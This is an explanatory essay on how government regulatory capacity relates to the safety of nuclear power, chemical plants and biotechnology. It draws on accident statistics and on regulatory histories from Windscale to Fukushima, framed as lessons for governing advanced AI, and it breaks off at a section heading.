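# State capacity and the safe adoption of nuclear power, chemicals and biotechnology, with lessons for advanced AI

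## What does state capacity mean, and which technologies are compared?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, through its staff, money, information, legal powers and organisation. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some governments collect taxes, keep order and run schools better than others. It also matters for technologies that bring large benefits but can kill many people when something goes wrong. Nuclear power, large-scale chemical production and biotechnology (genetic engineering and laboratory work on dangerous microbes) are three such technologies that spread widely in the twentieth century. Some countries adopted them with few serious accidents, while others had disasters. Wealth alone does not explain the difference, since three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011 even though Japan was one of the world's richest countries.

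Researchers who want governments to regulate advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them, now often look to older industries for examples to follow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, lists two American agencies among the possible blueprints: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft. It describes this strand of work as "quite optimistic". That optimism is justified only if the design of such agencies contributed to the safety of what they oversaw.

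### Capacity, regime type, wealth and law

Most later definitions start from a distinction that the sociologist Michael Mann drew in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory, and this is the kind of state capacity that matters for a reactor or a chemical works. A Roman emperor had great despotic power and could have a man killed on a whim, but his control over the provinces was weak. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot simply seize an opponent's property, but they tax wages at source and can enforce a rule within the day almost anywhere.

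Mann thought the two kinds of power could vary independently. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to having both, though he suspected that despotism reduced their reach somewhat, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. This is a historical judgement that he did not support with measurements, but it is a reason not to assume that a government that can silence its critics can also run a competent inspectorate.

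In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defined governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. He left democracy out of the definition so that researchers could test whether it produces good government. The same reasoning applies to safety. A free press and elections may well help to expose a badly run plant, but researchers can check this only if the definition leaves them out.

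Wealth is harder to separate from capacity. *Bureaucracy and Growth* (Evans and Rauch, 1999) is a careful early attempt, covering 35 developing countries. It surveyed 126 experts about each country's main economic agencies, using questions an informed person could answer factually: whether officials entered by examination, whether they stayed for a career, and how their pay and prestige compared with those of private jobs. The experts were not asked how good the officials were, because people who know that a country is prospering tend to rate its bureaucracy highly. Ratings of a regulator made after a disaster risk a similar bias. The survey scores had a strong correlation with growth from 1970 to 1990 (r = 0.67, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one) and almost none with income at the start of that period (r = 0.05).

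So a poor country could have a professional civil service. But a good part of the association between bureaucracy and growth rested on the four East Asian "tigers" (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan). When Evans and Rauch added a marker for them, the standardised effect of bureaucracy on growth fell from 0.62 to 0.25, though it remained statistically significant. The result also concerns growth rather than safety.

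State capacity and income are much more closely linked across the whole world. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), combined 21 indicators, from tax collection to the frequency of censuses, into one yearly score per country for 1960 to 2015. Singapore, which one party has governed since independence, ranked in the top 25 in 2015, so the score does not simply measure democracy. It correlates at 0.79 with the logarithm of GDP per head, so income accounts for about 62 percent of the variation. VoxEU's *Bureaucracy and development* reports that, oil exporters aside, no country has reached high income with a below-average bureaucracy score. A comparison between a rich country and a poor one therefore cannot show whether expert regulators or newer equipment prevented accidents, which makes comparisons between countries of similar income more useful.

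State capacity is also different from strict law. A country can set the world's tightest limit on a toxic gas without employing anyone who can measure it. Hanson and Sigman cite Fukuyama's earlier distinction between the scope of a state and its strength. The United States government has a limited scope because it takes on relatively few tasks, but it is strong because it enforces its decisions within them very effectively. The strictness of a rule is part of scope, since it is a decision about what to control. Capacity is the state's ability to make plants act on that decision.

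National scores also hide large differences between agencies. Hanson and Sigman could not separate a state's powers to tax, coerce and administer in their data, and they concluded that the three tend to rise and fall together, but that finding is about whole countries. Fukuyama points to "islands of excellence" in the Brazilian government, and the World Bank's *Rethinking state capacity* finds that hiring by interview ranges from none to 30 percent across Brazilian public institutions, and from none to almost all in Ethiopia. Regulators within one country also vary in how far outsiders can hold them to account. Because a country can collect taxes well and still regulate reactors badly, the agency that oversees the hazard is the one to measure.

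Counting a state's staff is a poor way to measure its capacity. In Hanson and Sigman's data, the number of police officers per thousand people had almost no correlation with overall capacity (0.03). They suggest that weak states may hire more security personnel because they are weak, and that skill and organisation matter more than numbers.

Fukuyama argues against inferring state capacity from results, because results depend on much besides the state. Two governments with equal regulatory capacity can get different outcomes if one society is better organised to resist. Also, if a clean safety record is the evidence that a regulator is capable, then the claim that capable regulators prevent accidents is true by definition. Capacity therefore has to be measured by staff, budgets, powers and independence, and safety separately, which is hard because the worst accidents are rare.

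### Three dual-use technologies

Nuclear, chemical and biological technology are all dual-use, a term with several meanings. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarises the EU's export rules as covering items that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, describes two other meanings. The US National Academy of Sciences, writing about biology in 2004, was concerned with techniques that serve human betterment but that terrorists could misuse. Researchers at the University of Maryland also included unintended harm. Their wider sense is the useful one for comparing safety records. In this sense, a dual-use technology has large civilian benefits and can also cause mass harm, by accident or through deliberate misuse.

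A nuclear power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which drives a turbine. The radioactive fragments left in the fuel keep giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, at first around 6 percent of full power, so the operator (the company or agency that runs the plant) has to keep cooling the fuel long afterwards. If cooling fails, the fuel melts, and if the structures around it also fail, wind can carry radioactive material hundreds of kilometres and across borders, as it did from Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. There are few operators. A little over 400 power reactors run in about thirty countries, mostly under large utilities, many of them state-owned. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to the 3 to 5 percent a typical power station needs can also enrich it to the roughly 90 percent typical of a bomb, and chemical treatment of used fuel yields plutonium, which can also be used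 in bombs.

Chemical plants store and process substances that burn, explode or poison. Reactions can run out of control, valves can leak and warehouses can catch fire. The harm usually stays within a few kilometres and arrives within minutes or hours, but it can be severe. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the surrounding city. There are many thousands of operators, mostly private, ranging from multinational refineries to fertiliser depots and waterworks with a tank of chlorine. The Conversation's *Defining dual use research* uses chemistry as its example of a technology for both war and peace, because what is useful in industry or farming can also be used to make chemical weapons. Phosgene, which is used to make common plastics, killed soldiers in the First World War.

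Genetic engineering means changing an organism's DNA directly, for instance to make bacteria that produce insulin or maize that resists insects. An altered organism may spread or behave unexpectedly. A researcher who handles a dangerous virus or bacterium, engineered or natural, may catch it and carry it outside. Microbes can multiply as they spread, unlike a gas cloud, which thins, so in the worst case the harm has no geographical limit. Knowledge of how a pathogen infects people can help to make a vaccine or a weapon. The operators are universities, companies, hospitals and government laboratories, and these categories can overlap. Harris and colleagues observe, for example, that a government agency may pay for biodefence research in a private facility.

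Because of these differences, a modest number of inspectors can watch every reactor in a country, but no government can station an official in every chemical warehouse or biology laboratory. Harris and colleagues add that military deterrence has helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons for almost seventy years but works much less well against biological attacks, because materials are widespread and investigators may never identify the attacker. Preventing such attacks therefore depends more on civilian oversight.

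### What counts as safe adoption

Safe adoption means wide civilian use of a technology with few deaths, releases or thefts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards for its member states, includes both use and safety in its basic objective. The cover of its *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2010) gives that objective as protecting people and the environment from radiation "without unduly limiting the operation of facilities".

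Austria shows why the second half is necessary. It built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, held a referendum in 1978, and never started the reactor. The plant has had no nuclear accident, but it has also supplied no nuclear electricity. Counting that as a success would make prohibition the best safety policy for every technology. Calling it a failure of capacity would be just as odd, since the government did what voters had decided. Countries in Austria's position therefore fall outside a comparison of how well states managed reactors. Countries where an industry stays small because approvals take so long are harder to classify, because the regulator may have achieved safety by giving up part of the benefit.

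### The capacities and the tools

In a hazardous industry, state capacity rests mainly with the regulator, the public body that licenses, inspects and can stop the activity. The following capacities are the ones that reformers and accident inquiries most often single out, each with an imagined case:

1. A technical civil service, meaning permanent government staff with enough specialist knowledge to check an operator's claims themselves. An engineer at the regulator reruns a utility's calculation of how hot the fuel gets after a pipe breaks, and finds a mistake.
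2. Regulator independence. The chief regulator refuses to let a reactor restart before winter, against the energy minister's wishes, and keeps the job.
3. Inspection and enforcement. An inspector arrives unannounced at a warehouse, finds twice the permitted quantity of explosive fertiliser, and imposes a fine larger than the owner's savings.
4. Incident reporting and investigation. A technician reports a valve that stuck for ten seconds and hurt nobody, and within weeks every plant with that valve has checked it.
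5. The power to stop an activity. The regulator closes a laboratory's high-containment rooms the same afternoon, without first asking a court.

A regulator's independence in practice, meaning its actual freedom to decide against industry and ministers, can be much smaller than the legal independence its statute guarantees. When a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, political scientists call it regulatory capture. Fukuyama argues that the quality of an agency first rises and then falls as its autonomy grows. Politicians can restrict an agency that has too little autonomy with detailed orders or fill it with their friends, while an agency with too much sets its own goals, as the armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy. The best level depends on competence, so he would give skilled professionals much more freedom than corrupt or untrained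 officials. If he is right, an independent regulator without expert staff should do little for safety.

Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013) reports a common complaint that Fukuyama concentrated on governments and ignored governance by private bodies. The same objection applies to this list. The nuclear and chemical industries write and enforce safety rules for their own members, a practice known as self-regulation, and may deserve some of the credit for a good national safety record.

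The three industries use similar tools of oversight, which are most formal in nuclear power. A licence is a legal document in which the regulator authorises an operator to build a plant or carry out a specified activity. Under the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, the operator has to apply for a licence and can lose it. Losing it does not normally end the operator's prime responsibility for safety, so a company cannot normally escape responsibility for a dangerous site by giving up its licence.

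To get and keep a licence, the operator may have to submit a safety case for the regulator to review. This is a documented argument that its activity is acceptably safe. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors a guide to judging safety cases, with an appendix on the traps that an official review found after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the people who compiled it had assumed that the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. The value of a safety case therefore depends on the official who reviews it, which is one reason the technical civil service comes first on the list.

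Inspectors check whether the plant matches the documents. IAEA training material distinguishes planned inspections from reactive ones, which follow an event, and recommends enforcement in steps, from a warning letter to withdrawal of the licence. An incident report is a required or voluntary notice of an accident, a rule breach or a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not). A third-party audit is done by a body that is neither the operator nor the state, such as a certification firm. Audits can help a small regulator oversee more than it could alone, but the operator often chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The government also still needs someone who can judge the quality of the audits.

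## How can anyone tell whether a capacity made a country safer?

To show that good regulators predict safety, researchers have to measure the regulators before accidents happen, or at least from documents that predate them. The countries that scored well must then have fewer accidents than similar countries that scored badly, and the pattern should hold for countries and decades other than the ones that suggested it. This is much harder than finding a safe country with a good regulator. In most research on disasters, investigators instead start from an explosion or a meltdown, look for weaknesses in the agency that oversaw the plant, and usually find some. They would probably also find weaknesses at agencies whose plants never failed, but governments rarely commission inquiries into those agencies.

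Even if a capacity predicts a country's safety, that does not show that the capacity caused it. The number of dentists per head would probably predict a country's death rate from chemical accidents quite well, because rich countries tend to have both more dentists and fewer such deaths.

### What 400 quiet reactor-years can show

The worst accidents are so rare that most countries' records contain none. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted by the end of 2012. By then, the world had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), which gives one such accident per 1,906 reactor-years. The Rasmussen report, a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years.

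Suppose a country has run reactors for 400 reactor-years without a meltdown. For comparison, Spain had reached 378 reactor-years by the end of 2024 and Sweden 498, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025). Is the hypothetical country's true meltdown rate nearer to 1 in 2,000 reactor-years or 1 in 20,000?

If meltdowns happen independently and at a constant rate λ, the chance of having none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). Over 400 reactor-years, the chance of a clean record is 82 percent at a rate of one meltdown per 2,000 reactor-years (λT = 0.2) and 98 percent at one per 20,000 (λT = 0.02). Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally probable should therefore put only about 55 percent on the safer one after a clean record.

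The same formula gives an upper limit on the accident rate. If λT were 3, a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance, so the imaginary country's 400 clean reactor-years rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, only rates above about 1 in 133 reactor-years. That limit is about fourteen times the world rate in Raju's count. Doctors use the same shortcut for operations that have not yet gone wrong. If none of n patients had a complication, the risk is at most 3/n with 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

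The table shows how long a clean record has to be before it means much.

| Reactor-years without a meltdown | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 99% |
| 400 | 82% | 98% |
| 2,500 | 29% | 88% |
| 6,000 | 5% | 74% |

No country has 6,000 reactor-years of operating experience. The United States has the most, with 4,973, and had the Three Mile Island meltdown. France has 2,561, and Raju lists two partial meltdowns at its Saint-Laurent plant.

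Comparing two countries does not help much. If each has 400 reactor-years of operation, and good regulation gives one a meltdown rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years while the other's is 1 in 2,000, there is an 80 percent chance that neither has a meltdown. There is about an 18 percent chance that only the badly regulated country has one, and a nearly 2 percent chance that only the well-regulated country does, which would lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. Pooling ten countries of each kind gives 4,000 reactor-years per group, and there is still a 14 percent chance that the badly regulated group has no meltdowns.

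Officials often claim more than a short accident-free record can support. In 2011, after 335 reactor-years, India's prime minister called the country's record "impeccable". Raju calculated that even 394 accident-free reactor-years would justify only about 10 percent confidence that India's true accident rate is below 1 in 3,700 per reactor-year. The Rasmussen report had also called it significant that about 200 commercial reactor-years had passed without fuel melting.

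It would be equally wrong to treat 1 in 133 as an estimate of the country's risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, and they recommend starting from whatever outside information exists. Raju starts from the accident rate in the rest of the world, scales it up or down if there is reason to think the country worse or better, and then updates it with the country's own record. This is a sensible way to guess India's risk, but it is little use for finding out whether regulators matter, because India had under 3 percent of the world's reactor-years and the analyst has to assume in advance how much countries differ.

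The world rate is also uncertain. Counting the three Fukushima reactors as one accident lowers Raju's figure to 1 in 2,541, and Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated 1 in 3,704. They also found little or no improvement in safety from learning from past accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used.

### Why comparisons between countries mislead

More data would not solve the other problems. One is that rich countries tend to have both better regulators and better plants. Wood and Fabbri (2019), in *Challenges and opportunities for assessing global progress in reducing chemical accident risks*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, note that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have far fewer deaths from chemical accidents than other countries. They conclude that efforts to control the risk there have largely worked. They may be right, but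 rich countries also have faster ambulances and fewer people living next to factories, and comparing the two groups does not show how much each factor contributed. Better equipment may have contributed less than one would expect, since according to a chapter from the Joint Research Centre, advances in control technology have not necessarily produced a significant fall in chemical disasters.

Governments often create a capacity because of a disaster, as European governments did when they tightened chemical law after a 1976 release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy. A researcher who compared today's regulators with the accidents of the past fifty years could easily find that countries with strong regulators have worse safety records, even if those regulators prevented accidents. Measuring capacity as it stood before the accidents avoids the simplest form of this error, but governments with especially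 dangerous industries may still have built stronger regulators from the start.

Good reporting makes a country look less safe. *Understanding our chemical accident risks* (Wood, 2020) uses press reports from around the world to count chemical incidents in 2020. It found 589 incidents and 189 deaths in OECD countries, and 502 incidents and 936 deaths elsewhere. Judged by incidents alone, the OECD looks more dangerous. This is partly because its members have a lot of industry, and probably also because their newspapers cover a warehouse fire that hurt nobody, while a similar fire in a poorer country goes unrecorded.

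Raju suggests scaling a country's estimated meltdown rate by its number of minor incidents relative to other countries. This would penalise countries that report honestly unless every country detects and records such incidents equally well. The number of reports also tends to rise when scrutiny increases. Drug regulators have faced the same difficulty. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises companies against using voluntary reports to work out how common a side effect is.

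Secretive states also distort the comparison by hiding accidents. The Soviet government concealed the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Mayak, in the Urals, for about three decades. Researchers have no official list of accidents to fill such gaps. The IAEA does not publish one, so Rose and Sweeting used data from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. The database behind *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) came from searches for phrases such as "nuclear power" in the same sentence as words such as "meltdown", which can find only accidents that somebody wrote about.

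Zero reported accidents is stronger evidence of safety in some countries than in others. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which no one reports a burglary. If 99 percent of residents answered, burglary is at least rare, but if only 10 percent did, the survey is very weak evidence of that. For accidents, the equivalent of the response rate is how freely workers, journalists and inspectors can speak.

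Wealth makes regulators look more useful than they are, while reforms after disasters, honest reporting and official secrecy make them look less useful. Nobody has measured the size of each bias across countries, so a correlation between capacity and safety could be too high or too low.

### What researchers count instead of disasters

Because disasters are rare, one approach is to count more common events that seem related to them. Emergency shutdowns, in which the operator or an automatic system stops a reactor at once, are frequent enough for statistics. But a shutdown is also how the safety system is meant to work. A company can lower its count either by maintaining its plant well or by keeping a reactor running when it should be shut down.

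The number of rule breaches on record depends as much on the inspectors as on the plant. A regulator that doubles its inspections will record more breaches the next year even if nothing at the sites has changed, so an industry can look less safe because its regulator is better.

Deaths are much harder to overlook than minor injuries. Wood and Fabbri write that accident databases have always recorded deaths, while counts of injuries are precise only for severe ones. But most deaths at work come from falls, vehicle accidents and similar events, which may have little to do with the risk of an explosion. BP took its improving injury rates as a sign that its American refineries were safe, until an explosion at Texas City killed 15 workers in 2005.

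Releases of toxic or radioactive material are closer to the actual harm, but the number recorded depends on whether monitors are in the right places and on the legal threshold for reporting. The sizes of releases are also hard to add up. According to Wood and Fabbri, one report gives the cubic metres spilled and another the length of river affected, and few include the cost of cleaning up.

Nuclear researchers also use precursors, events in which some protections against a meltdown failed but others held. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* is an open collection of 1,250 nuclear events for this purpose. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) combines precursors with engineering models of a plant to estimate how much risk each event carried. This method uses far more information than a count of eight meltdowns, but it still depends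 on whether operators report the events and how well the models estimate their risk.

*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) describes a known weakness of the models. They assume that the events that start an accident occur independently of the condition of the plant's protections. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a 10 percent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

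Chemical risk is even harder to measure, mainly because there is no equivalent of the reactor-year. Refineries and fertiliser plants hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, but so do food factories that use ammonia for refrigeration. The EU had more than 12,000 high-hazard sites under its Seveso Directive in 2017, and a count of sites gives a fireworks store the same weight as a refinery. The choice of denominator can also change the result. Countries outside the OECD had about five times as many deaths in the 2020 press reports, but they also have nearly five times the population, so the rate per head was about the same. Relative to economic output, OECD countries had fewer deaths, because they produce more than half of the world's output.

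Official accident counts also have gaps. Wood and Fabbri report that the EU's accident database leaves out pipelines, transport and smaller sites, and that the United States has no reference database of accidents for the 16,000 fixed sites under its risk-management law. EU members have reported around 30 major accidents a year since 1994. The average is 31 with the 13 countries that joined from 2004 onwards and 27 without them, so part of any trend comes from the EU getting larger. If the industry grew, a flat count could also hide safety improvements.

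Wood and Fabbri are right that national totals of serious accidents are usually too small to support a conclusion, except in large industrial economies and in places where accidents are very common. But they go slightly too far in calling years without a serious accident "simply evidence of the role of probability", since a clean record across thousands of sites is some evidence of safety.

Wood and Fabbri propose measuring risk before accidents happen. For example, a company can track how long it operates with broken safety-critical equipment. No common standard exists for such indicators, so they cannot yet be used to rank countries. Wood and Fabbri also suggest scoring how well governments oversee the hazard, and the Joint Research Centre has built such an index for nine of the EU's neighbours. These scores may help a ministry plan, but they cannot be used to test whether oversight makes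 a country safer, because they measure the oversight itself.

### Ranking the evidence

Comparisons between countries remove fewer of these problems than the few other designs used to study regulators. The thirty or so countries with power reactors are too few to separate the effects of the regulator, national income, reactor design and local earthquake risk. Comparing countries of similar income helps separate out the effect of income, but not the others. Comparisons between countries are most useful for refuting simple claims, such as that wealth guarantees safety, and for suggesting what to study more closely.

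Comparing one country before and after a reform is better than comparing different countries, because a country's geography, reactors and income change slowly. But reforms tend to follow disasters, and a quiet period is likely after a disaster anyway. If a country with 40 reactors reforms its regulator after a meltdown, and the true rate stays at one meltdown per 2,000 reactor-years, it still has an 82 percent chance of a decade without another meltdown. A reform may also change the reporting rules, so that recorded incidents rise even as safety improves. The evidence is more convincing when the researcher uses a frequent outcome that was recorded the same way throughout, and compares the country with similar ones that did not reform over the same years.

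Comparing sites within one country gives stronger evidence still. Plants in different districts face the same national law and a similar press, yet some get more inspections or more experienced inspectors. But regulators may send inspectors where they expect trouble. Many European authorities rate sites partly on their accident history and past compliance, according to Wood and Fabbri, and these ratings can determine how often inspectors visit. The most inspected sites will then have the worst records even if every visit helps. Good studies therefore look for differences in inspection unrelated to danger, such as those caused by a budget cut or the distance to the inspector's office. Comparisons within one country cannot test the effect of anything the whole country shares, including the independence of a national regulator.

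Randomised inspections give the most trustworthy evidence on a narrow question, which is whether inspecting workplaces reduces injuries. If a lottery decides which of several thousand eligible workplaces are inspected, the inspected and uninspected groups are alike on average, so any later difference in injuries beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the inspections. The injury data should come from a source other than the inspectors, such as insurance claims, because inspectors may find injuries that would otherwise go unrecorded, making the inspected workplaces look worse. However, no government is likely to assign independence or expert staff to its regulators by lottery, and these trials measure ordinary injuries rather than major accidents.

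Randomisation would not solve the problem of rarity either. Suppose a lottery placed half of the 417 operating reactors on the IAEA's list under regulators who cut the risk of a meltdown to a tenth of the usual level. If the usual risk were 1 in 2,000 per reactor per year, there would still be roughly a one in three chance that neither half had a meltdown in a decade.

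## Did countries with independent nuclear regulators run safer reactors?

An independent regulator does not guarantee that a country's reactors won't melt down. The United States created a legally independent nuclear regulator in 1975 and had the Three Mile Island meltdown four years later. France kept its regulator inside the industry ministry until 2006, and none of the 58 reactors in its main fleet has melted down. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a regulator too close to the industry can leave a serious danger unexamined for years, as Japan's did before Fukushima.

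Under IAEA standards, governments should have an "effectively independent" nuclear regulator. Bacon-Dussault, in *Independence of Nuclear Regulators*, explains that such an agency can be part of the government if it can decide on safety without undue pressure from ministers, the companies it licenses, or campaigners for or against nuclear power. Controlling its own money and staff helps it do this.

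Bacon-Dussault also cites an earlier comparison, which found that countries with a tradition of state direction tended to have weaker regulators inside the government, while more laissez-faire countries had independent ones. France, Germany and Switzerland were in the first group, and Canada and the United States in the second. Countries with independent regulators therefore tend to differ in other ways too, such as who owns the reactors. Of the five countries, only the United States has lost a large modern reactor to an accident, which is weak evidence about either group.

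| Country | Oversight before the event | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The reactor's operator supervised itself | Windscale fire, 1957 | Licensing law (1959) and a nuclear inspectorate |
| United States | One agency promoted and regulated until 1975, then a separate regulator | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Stricter operator training, inspectors based at every plant |
| Soviet Union | Ministries, with a separate state inspectorate from 1983 | Chernobyl, 1986 | A new ministry took over the plants |
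| Japan | Agency inside the industry ministry | Fukushima, 2011 | New regulatory authority (2012) |
| France | Service inside the industry ministry | Fallout from Chernobyl, 1986 | Independent authority (2006), merged with its technical institute (2025) |
| South Korea | Science ministry | Fukushima, 2011 | Separate commission (2011) |
| India | Board answering to the atomic energy establishment | Fukushima, 2011 | Board gained a basis in statute (2025) |

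### Windscale, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In October 1957, a reactor that made plutonium for bombs at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, caught fire and burned for days. Fans cooled the reactor by blowing air through the core and out of a chimney, so radioactive iodine drifted over nearby farms. Officials had farmers pour away milk from about 500 square kilometres. The UK Atomic Energy Authority both ran the reactor and supervised its safety, and no outside inspector had the power to stop it. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, published only a summary of the inquiry, and the full report stayed secret for thirty years.

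Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959, and a new Nuclear Installations Inspectorate began to license commercial power stations. It sat within the Ministry of Power, which was also responsible for energy supply, so it had only modest legal independence. The Atomic Energy Authority's own sites, including Windscale, at first needed no licence. No British power station has since had an accident on the scale of the Windscale fire. The inspectorate may deserve some of the credit, but the power stations also had a safer cooling system than the reactor that burned. They circulated carbon dioxide in a closed loop instead of blowing air over the fuel and releasing it outside.

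In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Congress split the two jobs in a 1974 law, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975. Bacon-Dussault treats the new commission as a model of effective independence. About 90 percent of the agency's budget comes from fees on the companies it regulates. The president appoints the commissioners but can remove them only for cause and cannot ordinarily direct their decisions. The legal protection has limits, since President Trump dismissed a commissioner in June 2025 without stating a cause.

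On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to think that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as then organised and staffed, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It found that the regulator had concentrated on large equipment failures, neglected operator training, and kept some of its predecessor's promotional outlook. The regulator had been legally independent since 1975, but many of the same people still worked there under much the same rules.

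Afterwards, the agency tightened training requirements and placed inspectors at every plant. The operators founded an institute to check one another, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes its close links to their mutual insurer. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another meltdown. At one meltdown per 2,000 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without one would be only about 11 percent, so American reactors probably became safer than the historical average. We can't tell from the accident record how much of the improvement came from the regulator, the institute or longer experience, because all three changed over the same years.

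The Soviet Union set up a separate state committee to supervise nuclear safety in 1983, three years before the Chernobyl accident. The ministries had approved the design of Chernobyl's reactors long before the committee existed. At low power, steam bubbles in the cooling water sped up the reaction instead of slowing it down. The control rods had graphite tips that could briefly add power as the rods entered the core. Soviet specialists had seen this second effect in 1983 during tests at another plant in Lithuania, but the designers had not made the changes they promised.

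On 26 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl ran a delayed electrical test at very low power with several protections switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. An international advisory group that reassessed the accident in 1992 blamed the reactor's design, a poor safety culture and a regulatory regime too weak to resist pressure for production. The case supports the view that a weak regulator is dangerous, but it doesn't show how much the regulator contributed, because the Soviet government was also secretive and the reactor had a flawed design and no Western-style containment building.

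Accidents also change practice in countries that don't reform their regulators. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, the worldwide rate of nuclear incidents and accidents dropped significantly after Chernobyl. A country that reformed its regulator in the late 1980s would therefore probably have seen fewer incidents even without the reform.

### What the inquiries found in Japan

Japan's regulator from 2001 was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), an arm of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office, with a staff of about 100, was supposed to check NISA's work. The IAEA reviewed this system in 2007 and recommended improvements. But according to Bacon-Dussault, it did not specifically mention in its report that NISA answered to the promoting ministry, or that senior people moved between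 the regulators, the ministry and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi. Later inquiries treated these ties as a main cause of the 2011 disaster.

*Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) describes how Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, failed to examine the tsunami risk. The plant's licence assumed that no tsunami would rise more than 3.1 metres, the height a 1960 earthquake in Chile had produced on that coast. In 2002, TEPCO voluntarily raised its assumption to 5.7 metres, even though the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling stood at 4 metres. NISA neither reviewed the new figure nor updated the licence. A senior NISA official confirmed that the agency had never commissioned or reviewed any modelling of how far a tsunami would run up the slope at the plant.

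In 2008, TEPCO modelled a repeat of an earthquake that struck the region in 869. The preliminary result was a wave that would run up more than 15 metres, while the main buildings stood on ground 10 metres high. TEPCO doubted the model, apparently did not follow it up, and told NISA about it only on 7 March 2011. The tsunami arrived four days later, about 13 metres high before it reached land. In February 2011, NISA had approved another ten years of operation for the oldest reactor, after a review that dealt mainly with ageing equipment.

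The Japanese parliament's own investigation reported in 2012. Its central finding, according to Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*, was long-standing collusion between regulators and industry. In one episode it described, regulators told the power companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all electricity, then asked the companies to write the justification, which is an example of regulatory capture.

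Other investigators put more weight on a mistaken belief that the plants were safe. The IAEA (2016) found that it was unclear which body made the decisions and that the inspection programme was too limited, but also that everyone involved held this belief and reinforced it in one another. Acton and Hibbs list NISA's lack of independence among several causes, but suggest that the most important may have been the belief that a severe accident was impossible. The remedy depends on which account is right, because moving a regulator out of the ministry helps an official who sees a danger but gives way to pressure much more than one who sees no danger.

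An independent regulator would have faced the same scientific uncertainty. Shortly before the Fukushima disaster, the government's earthquake research body was forecasting a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in the region, but the actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0. Acton and Hibbs therefore say only that better practice "might" have predicted the tsunami. But it doesn't take hindsight to fault NISA for failing to review the tsunami modelling, because the IAEA had called for such modelling at coastal plants as early as 1983.

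Japan replaced both bodies in 2012 with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority. The conference paper *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority*, which draws on documents and interviews, attributes the new agency's ability to defy pressure from supporters of nuclear power to expertise built up within the agency and its distance from the rest of Japan's powerful bureaucracy. This fits Fukuyama's argument that autonomy works best with competent staff.

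The ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) is less reassuring about the new rules. It calls them "homework style" because the regulator anticipates as many dangers as it can and the operators carry out the tasks it sets. Even very strict rules of this kind can revive the belief that a plant is safe because it has met them. It is too early to tell from the accident record whether the new authority is better, because few of Japan's reactors have run under it. Of the 59 reactors the country had built, nine were operating in August 2019.

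### The plant that survived under the same regulator

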